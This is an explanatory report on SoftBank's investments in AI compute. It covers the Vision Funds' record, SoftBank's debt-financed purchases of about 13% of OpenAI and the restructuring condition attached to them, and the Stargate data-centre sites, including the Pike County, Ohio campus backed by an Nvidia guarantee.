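# SoftBank's money and the race to build AI computing power

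## The first Vision Fund and its way of investing

SoftBank Group Corp. is a Japanese investment company run by Masayoshi Son, who founded it in 1981 as a software wholesaler. It is one of the largest backers of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and finances data centres that OpenAI will use. By November 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and just reported a quarterly loss of ¥1.12 trillion (about $7.1 billion), its first in nearly two years, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

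AI developers need investors to pay for compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run their models. SoftBank's money may have increased the total amount of compute, or it may have replaced money that other investors would have provided. Son had tried investing on this scale once before, with the first Vision Fund, which now has nine years of results.

### Who owns what

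SoftBank is the parent company of two large investment funds, Vision Fund 1 and Vision Fund 2, and Son is its chairman and chief executive. According to SoftBank's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), wholly owned SoftBank subsidiaries manage both funds, and committees within those subsidiaries choose the investments. The funds differ in whose money they invest.

Vision Fund 1 began in October 2016, when SoftBank (2016) announced a non-binding memorandum with the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. PIF would consider investing up to $45 billion over five years, alongside at least $25 billion from SoftBank. By May 2017 commitments had passed $93 billion, and the backers included Apple, Foxconn, Qualcomm, Sharp and the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala (SoftBank, 2017). PIF's share was $45 billion, according to Axios' *SoftBank says it's raised $108 billion for Vision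 Fund 2* (2019), and Mubadala's was $15 billion, according to Fortune (2017). Together, the two Gulf states supplied about 60% of the fund, which closed at $98.6 billion. SoftBank's own share was about $33 billion, according to Global Venturing, and some $8.2 billion of that was in shares of Arm, the British chip designer, instead of cash.

The Saudis got less control than one might expect from their share. *SoftBank raises $93 billion for its massive tech fund* (Axios, 2017) cites a source who said PIF could stay out of deals above a certain size and sit in on deal meetings, but not vote in them. The outside investors did get some protection. Of the $98.6 billion, $40.0 billion was preferred equity, which earns a fixed 7% a year and has first claim on the fund's money. It works much like a loan, so the ordinary investors keep more of the gain when investments do well but take the loss first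 when they do badly.

Vision Fund 2 was supposed to repeat the arrangement. In July 2019 SoftBank announced memoranda worth about $108 billion, including $38 billion from SoftBank itself. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Abu Dhabi was on the list, although Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had offered another $45 billion the previous October and remarked, as The National recalled, "Without the PIF, there will be no SoftBank Vision Fund." The outside investors on the list did not invest either, so SoftBank went ahead with its own money. Venture Capital Journal's *SoftBank bets $30bn of its own capital on Vision Fund II* attributed their absence to the first fund's underwhelming performance.

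SoftBank now holds 82.75% of Vision Fund 2's ordinary equity, and a company that Son controls holds the other 17.25%. By March 2026, Son's company had paid no cash for its stake. It owed the fund about $3.1 billion at 3% annual interest, secured by the stake itself, Son's personal guarantee and a deposit of his SoftBank shares. The company receives nothing until the fund's value, net of borrowings, exceeds 130% of what the investments cost, and the last restrictions lift only at 200%. In June 2026 the ratio was about 119% before subtracting borrowings. Son, who directs SoftBank's strategy, therefore has a personal interest in large further rises in the fund's valuations, in addition to his interest as a SoftBank shareholder.

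SoftBank's *Investor Briefing* (2026) gives the position of both funds at the end of June 2026:

| | Vision Fund 1 | Vision Fund 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $98.6 billion | $143.2 billion |
| Cost of investments | $87.8 billion | $110.7 billion |
| Value to date, including holdings already sold | $116.9 billion | $131.3 billion |
| Paid out to investors | $71.1 billion | $9.9 billion |

The OpenAI shares, about 13% of the company, belong to Vision Fund 2. "Gulf-backed" is a fair description of the first fund and a misleading one for this stake. SoftBank raised much of the money by borrowing. Goto (2025), in *Message from Our CFO*, described $15 billion of loans that covered the first big OpenAI payment of 2025 and the purchase of a chip company, and the last $10 billion, in October 2026, came from foreign-currency bonds, as reported in 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). (Abu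 Dhabi money does reach OpenAI's data centres by a separate route, through the investor MGX's part in Stargate.)

### How one cheque reprices a company

In a start-up investment, the pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money valuation adds that money. If an investor puts $100 million into a company at a pre-money valuation of $400 million, the post-money valuation is $500 million and the investor owns a fifth of the company.

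A year later, someone invests $200 million at a pre-money valuation of $800 million, so the company is now worth $1 billion on paper. The new shares reduce the first investor's stake from 20% to 16%, but that stake is now worth $160 million, a gain of $60 million without selling any shares. Funds record holdings at fair value, their current estimated price, so they can count a gain like this as profit immediately.

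This way of valuing a company has two weaknesses. It applies the newest buyer's price to every share, even though that buyer has bought only a fifth of the company and its shares often carry protections that older ones lack. An investor with enough money can also lead both rounds, and so set the price at which it values its own earlier purchase.

### Uber, WeWork and DiDi

SoftBank gave Vision Fund 1 preferred access to any investment of $100 million or more that fitted the fund's strategy, and most of the fund's investments were far larger. By mid-2019 it had made 71 investments totalling $64.2 billion, Business Standard reported, an average of about $900 million each. The fund offered a company more than it had planned to raise, usually at a higher valuation. The company spent the money on growing quickly, often by charging customers less than the service cost to provide. Rivals then had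 to find similar sums or lose market share.

WeWork followed this sequence most closely. It took long leases on office buildings and rented out desks on short ones. SoftBank completed a $4.4 billion investment in August 2017, according to LittleSis, a database of business and political connections, and the deal valued WeWork at about $20 billion. SoftBank invested again in January 2019, at a valuation of $47 billion. WeWork opened offices as fast as it could, and in 2018 it lost about $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion. When it tried to sell shares to the public in September 2019, investors would not pay anything close to $47 billion and the company withdrew the offer. SoftBank's rescue a month later valued it at around $8 billion. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and the reorganisation plan that a court approved the next year cancelled the old shares that both Vision Funds held.

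The Uber deal, the fund's best known, fits the pattern less well, because SoftBank bargained the price down and most of the money went to existing shareholders instead of into expansion. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought about 17% of the ride-hailing company. Most of the shares came from employees and early investors, at a price that valued Uber at roughly $48 billion, some 30% below its previous valuation. The group also bought a much smaller batch of new shares at the old valuation of about $68 billion, so Uber could keep quoting the higher number even though SoftBank paid far less on average. Uber listed in May 2019 at $45 a share, against the $33 or so that SoftBank had paid for most of its stake.

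Uber already had a high valuation before SoftBank invested in it. In 2016, before Vision Fund 1 existed, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) invested $3.5 billion directly in Uber at a valuation above $60 billion. PIF later invested in Vision Fund 1, so at least some of the fund's Gulf money came from an investor that could already invest in Silicon Valley without SoftBank.

DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, gained the market position that the money was meant to buy, but the stake still lost about three-quarters of its value. SoftBank credits DiDi with more than 70% of the Chinese market and over $32 billion of revenue in 2025. The stake cost $12.1 billion and was worth $3.2 billion in June 2026. Beijing's crackdown on the company after its 2021 listing in New York explains part of the loss.

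The evidence is weakest for the last step, pressure on rivals. While SoftBank was negotiating with Uber in August 2017, Son said publicly that it might invest in Lyft, Uber's American competitor, instead. The threat was effective because a company that refused SoftBank's money could expect its rival to get it. Lyft raised $1 billion that October from a group led by an Alphabet investment fund, but it had raised similar sums before, and the timing alone is not enough to show that SoftBank prompted this round. SoftBank's investments could also reduce competition. It held stakes in both Uber and Grab, a competitor in Southeast Asia, and in March 2018 Uber sold Grab its business there in return for shares in Grab.

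To measure the fund's effect on prices, researchers would need to compare start-ups that accepted its money with similar ones that did not, and track their rivals' later fundraising. Three famous companies are no substitute for that comparison. Low interest rates and competing bids from mutual funds, large technology companies and sovereign funds could also have raised prices in those years. WeWork is good evidence that one very large investor can hold a price far above what others will pay, but much weaker evidence of how far the fund moved prices across the market.

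The fund's results show how long paper gains can take to settle. In June 2019 SoftBank reported a return to date of 62%. Seven years later the fund's gains before fees were 33% of cost. The two figures may use different definitions, but by then the fund had returned or still held only $1.28 for every dollar investors had paid in. In 2023 the fund also sold its Arm shares, which had cost $8.2 billion, back to SoftBank, its parent, for $16.1 billion. The $7.9 billion profit therefore came from SoftBank itself, and it is equal to more than a quarter of the fund's total gain.

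### An AI fund?

Son now presents the Vision Funds as a long preparation for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. The first fund's founding announcement listed AI as one of many fields, along with the "internet of things", robotics, telecoms, computational biology, consumer internet businesses and financial technology. The fund had the right to take over stakes that SoftBank already held in a cancer-testing company (Guardant Health), two satellite operators (Intelsat and OneWeb), an online lender (SoFi), Arm and Nvidia. AI became the stated purpose in 2019, when SoftBank launched Vision Fund 2 to support the "continued acceleration of the AI revolution". By then, almost any business that used software to match customers with cars, rooms or loans could be called an "AI company".

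SoftBank's current classification of its holdings provides a rough test of the AI label. In 2026 it named the five largest holdings across its Vision Funds in "AI platforms" and the five largest in "physical AI", mostly robots and self-driving vehicles. Only two of the ten, the delivery-vehicle developer Nuro and TikTok's owner ByteDance, came from Vision Fund 1. ByteDance has been a success and is now a leading AI company in China, but the fund bought into it as a video and news business. The other eight, including OpenAI, belong to Vision Fund 2. That fund's record also depends heavily on OpenAI, on which it has a paper gain of about $45 billion. The rest of its investments are together roughly $25 billion below cost.

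Nvidia is the best-known miss. Vision Fund 1 held a multibillion-dollar stake early but sold all of it in January 2019, and Nvidia's chips went on to train most of the leading AI models. (SoftBank later bought Nvidia shares again and sold those for $5.83 billion in October 2025, partly to pay for OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).) Neither fund owned part of a leading American developer of language models until September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared. Vision Fund 2 then made the first of its OpenAI purchases, which reached $2.2 billion by the following March, according to SoftBank's *Toward the ASI Era*. If the funds had foreseen where AI was heading, they would probably have kept the Nvidia shares and invested in model developers sooner.

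Very little of the first fund's money paid for compute. It went on office leases, cheap taxi rides and shares bought from earlier owners. Even the Nvidia stake didn't fund any, because buying existing shares on the stock market gives the company no new cash. The fund is a precedent for bidding up prices in the AI race, though a mixed one given what SoftBank paid for Uber. OpenAI would use a cheque of the same size differently, since compute is among its largest costs. In 2017 no other technology fund came near $100 billion, but in 2025 AI companies raised $211 billion of venture capital, more than half the world total, according to *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO* (Clavel, 2026). With so many other investors bidding, it is harder to attribute the price of any AI company to SoftBank alone.

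## SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares

SoftBank bought its 13% of OpenAI in about two years, nearly all of it in two funding rounds. Vision Fund 2 started with small purchases in September 2024. On 31 March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, and planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of that (SoftBank, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). It was the largest funding round on record, according to PitchBook data (Ghaffary, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, 2025). The other investors ended up providing $11 billion, which brought the round to $41 billion, and SoftBank made its last payment on 26 December (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

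Two months later SoftBank agreed to buy another $30 billion of shares at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid in three equal parts in April, July and October 2026.

The two rounds and the early purchases add up to $62.2 billion, which is $2.4 billion less than the reported total. *SoftBank profits soar to $32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* (Chiou, 2026) reports that SoftBank invested $32.4 billion in OpenAI in the year to March 2026, and the 2025 round accounts for only $30 billion of that. SoftBank probably spent the other $2.4 billion on shares that OpenAI employees sold in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, since it was one of the buyers.

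| Date | SoftBank paid | Pre-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | several purchases |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion |
| Year to March 2026, outside the main rounds | $2.4 billion | probably about $500 billion |
| April, July and October 2026 | $30 billion | $730 billion |
| **Total** | **$64.6 billion** | |

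### The condition on the second payment

The 2025 agreement included a condition about how OpenAI was organised. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only up to a fixed cap, and any profit above that belonged to the nonprofit. The contract's term for these rules about who gets paid, and in what order, is the "economic waterfall".

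SoftBank's second payment would be up to $30 billion if the subsidiary recapitalised this waterfall by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise. Including the first $10 billion, OpenAI would receive up to $40 billion if it restructured in time and $20 billion if it didn't. The condition concerned how profits were divided and did not require the nonprofit to give up control, although OpenAI's own plan at the time would have had that effect.

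OpenAI had published that plan in December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It would run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charitable work. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares without caps.

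Critics thought the restructuring would end the nonprofit control that kept OpenAI accountable. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The nonprofit had a legal duty to put its mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, ahead of profit. The signatories feared that nobody could enforce this duty once the nonprofit lost control. On this view, SoftBank's condition created the kind of pressure that the old structure was meant to resist, because a board that judged the restructuring bad for the mission would have had to turn down $20 billion to reject it.

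OpenAI had already announced its restructuring plan three months before the agreement with SoftBank, and the investors who put $6.6 billion into its October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years. SoftBank's agreement brought the deadline forward by most of a year and made missing it much more expensive.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say because they supervise charities. Either could have gone to court to block the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring went through on 28 October. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The restructuring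 also removed the profit caps and gave the foundation about 26% of the shares instead of all profits above the caps.

Both attorneys general let this version proceed, with conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. The critics kept the nonprofit's formal control but lost the caps, which were the subject of SoftBank's condition. The deadline probably also strengthened the attorneys general's position, since OpenAI could not collect the full $40 billion until they were satisfied.

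### Who set the price

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, including the money they put in. Six months later, in the 2025 round, SoftBank agreed to a price about two-thirds higher. SoftBank supplied about 73% of the money in that round, so it had a large part in setting the price.

On the evidence so far, SoftBank didn't overpay for its OpenAI shares. WeWork's valuation collapsed as soon as other investors had to support it. But in October 2025, investors including Thrive Capital, MGX, T. Rowe Price and SoftBank itself bought OpenAI employees' shares at nearly twice the price SoftBank had paid in the spring. SoftBank's round may have encouraged the others, but they also had their own reasons to buy, including OpenAI's fast-growing revenue.

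In the 2026 round, SoftBank's share of the money fell to about 25%, or $30 billion of $122 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), but $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, SoftBank's share of the round is about a third.

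It is unclear whether the other investors would have accepted a $730 billion valuation without SoftBank. Amazon's and Nvidia's investments are weak evidence because both companies also sell to OpenAI. Amazon rents it computing capacity and Nvidia makes its chips, so some of their investment can return as sales, and they may accept a higher share price than an investor with nothing to sell. The roughly $10 billion from financial investors is better evidence, because these firms could profit only from the shares. Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, D.E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price led that part, and Coatue, Thrive and Altimeter were also due to join, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). But they invested after SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia had committed $110 billion, which made OpenAI much less likely to run short of cash.

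The latest round comes closer to testing OpenAI's price without SoftBank as lead investor. Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates led it, Dina (2026) reported in October 2026 in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. SoftBank took part, but neither it nor OpenAI has said how much it invested. Other participants include Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. The $1.25 trillion valuation in a round led by others suggests that the price did not depend on SoftBank's purchases.

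SoftBank probably had a bigger effect on how much OpenAI could raise, and how soon, than on the price per share. OpenAI had wanted up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, and by 6 November it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A week later the total was $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). AI shares had just fallen sharply, so it was a bad month to raise money. Even so, it is hard to see who else would have invested $30 billion in early 2025, when OpenAI's previous round had raised only $6.6 billion in total. The most likely alternative was a large technology company such as Amazon, which might have asked for a closer commercial tie in return.

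### The gain on paper

SoftBank re-estimates the fair value of its OpenAI shares every quarter, and any change goes straight into its profit or loss.

Suppose an investor puts $30 billion into a company at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, roughly the terms of the 2025 round. The investor then owns a tenth of the company. If new investors later agree that the company is worth $730 billion before their money arrives, and it has issued no other shares, the original investor's stake is worth $73 billion and it reports a profit of $43 billion.

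The new investors then pay the company $122 billion for new shares. The company is now worth $852 billion, and the first investor's stake shrinks from 10% to about 8.6%, which is called dilution. The investor loses no money at that moment, because 8.6% of $852 billion is still about $73 billion. Dilution hurts existing investors when a company sells new shares for less than the old ones are worth, or gives them away, for example as pay.

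SoftBank's own figures follow the same arithmetic. It held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. The 2026 round would have diluted that to about 9.4%, but the new $30 billion bought another 3.5%, bringing its stake to the 13% it reports.

By March 2026 SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI and valued the holding at $79.6 billion, a gain of $45 billion. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the roughly $46 billion in gains that the Vision Fund business made that year. SoftBank's group profit more than quadrupled, to about ¥5 trillion. By the end of September SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion and valued the holding at $99.6 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* The gain was still $45 billion because SoftBank had bought $20 billion of shares in April and July at the price it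 was already using to value its older ones, which raised the cost and the value equally.

The gain therefore changes suddenly when a new funding round sets a new price. If SoftBank adopts the November price, its holding will be worth roughly $160 billion, and its paper profit will about double without any payment from OpenAI.

These values may overstate what the holding is worth. SoftBank bought preferred shares. Under the 2025 terms, if OpenAI is sold or wound up, SoftBank is entitled to recover what it paid before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Such protection is one reason the latest share price can overstate the value of a company's other shares. SoftBank's protection ends if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, because the preferred shares then convert into ordinary ones.

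### Borrowing to buy

SoftBank has paid for its OpenAI shares with loans and asset sales, as Peers, a columnist at The Information, pointed out in August 2026. The big technology companies, by contrast, pay for much of their AI spending with cash from their own businesses.

Besides selling its Nvidia shares, SoftBank sold about $9 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile US in mid-2025. It kept its Arm shares and borrowed against them instead. In October 2025 SoftBank was close to getting a $5 billion loan backed by Arm shares to help fund that year's OpenAI payments, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks $5 Billion Margin Loan Backed by Arm Stock* (2025).

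SoftBank relied on debt from the start for its 2026 purchases. In March it arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term financing. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a loan of up to $40 billion from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks, with no collateral, due in March 2027. SoftBank drew $10 billion for its April payment to OpenAI and another $10 billion for its July payment.

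SoftBank then replaced the bridge loan well before the deadline. In September about 20 banks lent it $11.87 billion for two years, more than the $10 billion it had asked for, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The same week, SoftBank said it would repay the $25.9 billion it still owed on the bridge loan. On 24 September it announced a sale of foreign-currency bonds, which paid for the last $10 billion of OpenAI shares, according to TMTPost's *软银完成对OpenAI追加投资最后一笔100亿美元，累计投资达646亿美元*.

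SoftBank's gains on OpenAI helped to make room for this debt. Its policy is to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% in an emergency. In March 2026 the ratio was 17.0%, and the holdings minus the debt were worth ¥40.1 trillion, according to SoftBank's *Fiscal 2025 in review*. These figures imply holdings of about ¥48 trillion and net debt of about ¥8 trillion. From there, SoftBank could have borrowed and invested roughly $32 billion before reaching 25%. Without the $45 billion paper gain on OpenAI, it could have borrowed only about $17 billion. The 2026 round raised the value of SoftBank's old OpenAI shares, and the higher value made it easier for SoftBank to stay within its own limit while borrowing $30 billion for new ones. (It could also have sold more assets to make room.)

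Lenders were more doubtful about the OpenAI shares than SoftBank was in its accounts. In the spring of 2026, SoftBank asked banks for a $10 billion loan against its stake. Some balked at lending against shares that don't trade on any exchange, and in May SoftBank cut the request to as little as $6 billion. In July it went back to $10 billion and offered its own guarantee, so the banks could claim the money from SoftBank if the shares didn't cover the loan, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). By contrast, The Next Web noted that when SoftBank borrowed $8 billion in 2018 against its shares in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the lenders knew they could sell those shares the next morning.

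SoftBank got the $10 billion loan in August. The collateral is the borrower's cash account. Singh explains that SoftBank has not formally pledged its OpenAI shares, although news reports often describe them as the collateral. If the value of those shares falls far enough, SoftBank has to put in more cash or repay the loan. This would tend to happen when AI shares in general were falling. Arm, the other large asset SoftBank could sell or borrow against, would probably be losing value too. SoftBank's other AI investments might also be in trouble then, because it finances data centres that OpenAI is due to lease.

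SoftBank had ¥3.5 trillion (about $22 billion) of cash in March 2026 and could have repaid the whole loan, so the loan alone is not dangerous. The larger problem is that SoftBank has borrowed tens of billions of dollars, some of it due within two years, to buy shares it cannot easily sell. Listing OpenAI on the stock market would help, because SoftBank could then sell some shares and lenders could see a daily price. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026 while the company dealt with safety concerns. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% the following Monday.

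Borrowing on this scale also makes it more likely that SoftBank's money was additional. Banks and bondholders don't usually buy shares in unlisted start-ups, and many of them could not have put this money into OpenAI directly. They lent it to SoftBank, which has other assets it can use to repay them, and SoftBank used it to buy OpenAI shares. If SoftBank had not invested, some of its $64.6 billion would probably have come from other investors, but much of the lenders' money would have gone elsewhere.

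## Stargate and the Ohio campus

Besides buying shares in OpenAI, SoftBank promised to finance OpenAI's data centres. On 21 January 2025 Son, Sam Altman and Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years. It would begin investing $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were to provide the first equity.

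### The argument over the money

Elon Musk, who ran a rival AI developer and was suing OpenAI, replied within hours, "They don't actually have the money." He added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". Altman said this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, where construction had already started.

That site, in Abilene, Texas, was poor evidence of what SoftBank was funding. Heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that Abilene and OpenAI's other projects with Oracle were apparently going ahead outside the Stargate company and without SoftBank. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to put $19 billion into Stargate, so most of the first $100 billion would have to come from elsewhere. Six months after the announcement, The Wall Street Journal reported that Stargate had not completed a deal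 for any data centre.

Musk was therefore right that nobody had $100 billion ready to spend. But SoftBank later raised tens of billions of dollars, most of which it spent on OpenAI shares. "Stargate" now refers to OpenAI's large American data centres, whoever pays for them, so there is no single $500 billion fund whose spending anyone could check.

### Sites and capacity

Power figures for data centres are easy to misread because some cover the whole site and others cover only the electricity that reaches the computers, known as IT power. Cooling and electrical losses account for much of the difference. In the table, most planned sizes are for whole sites, and the running capacity is IT power.

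Information about the developers and backers comes mainly from Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker*. The best source for operating capacity is the research group Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements. In April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites, of which only Abilene was operating, and projected more than 9 GW by 2029. OpenAI had not yet signed its lease in Pike County, Ohio.

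| Partner | Site | Builders and known backers | Planned | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Lancium, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure | 1.2 GW | 824 MW (November 2026) |
| Oracle | Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 GW | none (July 2026) |
| Oracle | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex, Blue Owl | up to 1.5 GW | none (April 2026) |
| Oracle | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, DigitalBridge | 1 GW | none (April 2026) |
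| Oracle | Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | over 1 GW | none (April 2026) |
| SoftBank | Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, with money from SoftBank, OpenAI and Ares | 1.2 GW | none (November 2026) |
| SoftBank | Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | no firm figure | none (April 2026) |
| SoftBank | Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, with a guarantee from Nvidia | 10 GW | none (November 2026) |

Nearly two years after the announcement, Abilene is the only one of these sites known to be running. It has grown quickly from about 0.3 GW in April. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its computing power at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips, and according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, it also owns those planned for Shackelford County, where construction is well advanced. Thomas (2026) reported in the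 Cleanview newsletter that in November Texas permitted 620 gas engines, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, to power the Shackelford site.

Oracle's sites are not entirely separate from SoftBank's. At the end of 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment firm that backs Vantage. But Vantage had taken on the Shackelford project months earlier, so the purchase can't be why the project started.

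SoftBank builds mainly through SB Energy, which began as a solar farm developer in 2019 and turned to data centres in 2025. In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in the company, and OpenAI chose it to build and operate the 1.2 GW site in Milam County (OpenAI, 2026). By November SB Energy had 753 MW of IT power under contract and under construction there, according to a summary of its latest share-sale filing in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). At the ratios SB Energy uses for its other sites, 1.2 GW of electricity would supply roughly 860 to 960 MW of computers, so some of the planned capacity may not be under contract yet.

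SB Energy's first data centre to earn money will probably be Cosmos, a much smaller one in Austin with 50 MW of IT power. Its customer is SoftBank itself, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026).

SoftBank's sites are running late. In September 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank expected Lordstown and Milam County together to provide 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Construction Dive reported that Lordstown was due to start operating in 2026. With four months left, SB Energy still had no data centre operating.

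Oracle planned to add 600 MW at Abilene, but Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), OpenAI has also discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity after candidates who favour limits on data centres won seats in the November elections.

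### The Ohio campus

Most of SoftBank's planned capacity is in Pike County, in southern Ohio, where the US government once enriched uranium. SB Energy will build, own and operate the PORTS-Pike campus there, and OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it pays rent on each part only once SB Energy finishes it. It expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

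News reports describe the campus as either 8 GW or 10 GW. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of new power generation, which NVIDIA (2026) equates to 8 GW of IT power. OpenAI is leasing all 8 GW. Nvidia has agreed to support the first 4.25 GW and has an option on the other 3.75 GW.

Very little of the Ohio campus exists yet. Satellite images from early November show cleared land near the first two building plots but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Pike County was still asking residents to comment on its draft agreement with SB Energy, which allows up to 17 buildings (Pike County, 2026).

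Electricity will probably decide how fast the campus grows. The first 800 MW can rely largely on the existing grid. Later phases need new transmission lines and about 9.2 GW of gas-fired power plants, more than the output of eight typical nuclear reactors. SB Energy will not own those plants. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a different SoftBank affiliate is developing them. A US-Japan investment partnership is supposed to fund them, but Cape Fear Advisors found that SB Energy had no agreement with any government body to fund or build them. Ohio's siting board is reviewing the first plant, of 1.77 GW, with hearings in December and January. A second plant, of 5 GW, had no formal application by mid-November.

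### Why the lenders wanted Nvidia

A developer must pay for land, transformers and buildings years before a tenant pays any rent. It borrows most of that money, and the lenders rely on the tenant's promised rent for repayment. In Ohio the tenant is OpenAI, which says it will pay out of future revenue and money raised from investors. SB Energy values its data-centre leases at $430 billion, most of which is for 20 years in Ohio, so OpenAI's rent on everything SB Energy has under contract would be roughly $20 billion a year.

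Nvidia's guarantee protects the owner and its lenders if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent, and then try to sell (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Nvidia pays only the difference between what SB Energy can recover and a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum for some buildings were $10 billion and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia whatever it pays out, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

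Dina stresses that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings, not the rent. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in the Reuters article *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, report that the guarantee also covers part of the lease and power payments. The distinction matters less to a lender than it might seem, because a data centre's value depends mostly on the rent it can earn.

Nvidia can owe at most $105 billion under the guarantee. In July it had discussed backing a $250 billion loan for the whole campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% on the day of that news, according to Hong's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026). Investors worried that Nvidia was paying to create demand for its own chips. The final guarantee covers only about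 half the campus, so the amount per gigawatt of IT power fell by only about a fifth, from roughly $31 billion to $25 billion.

Nvidia's promise is still generous for that half. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on 8.8 GW of data centres, excluding chips, or about $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first 4.25 GW would cost about $84 billion, less than the maximum Nvidia has promised. Nvidia has good reason to be generous, because it will be the only supplier of AI chips on the campus and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects up to $200 billion of revenue from the first phase.

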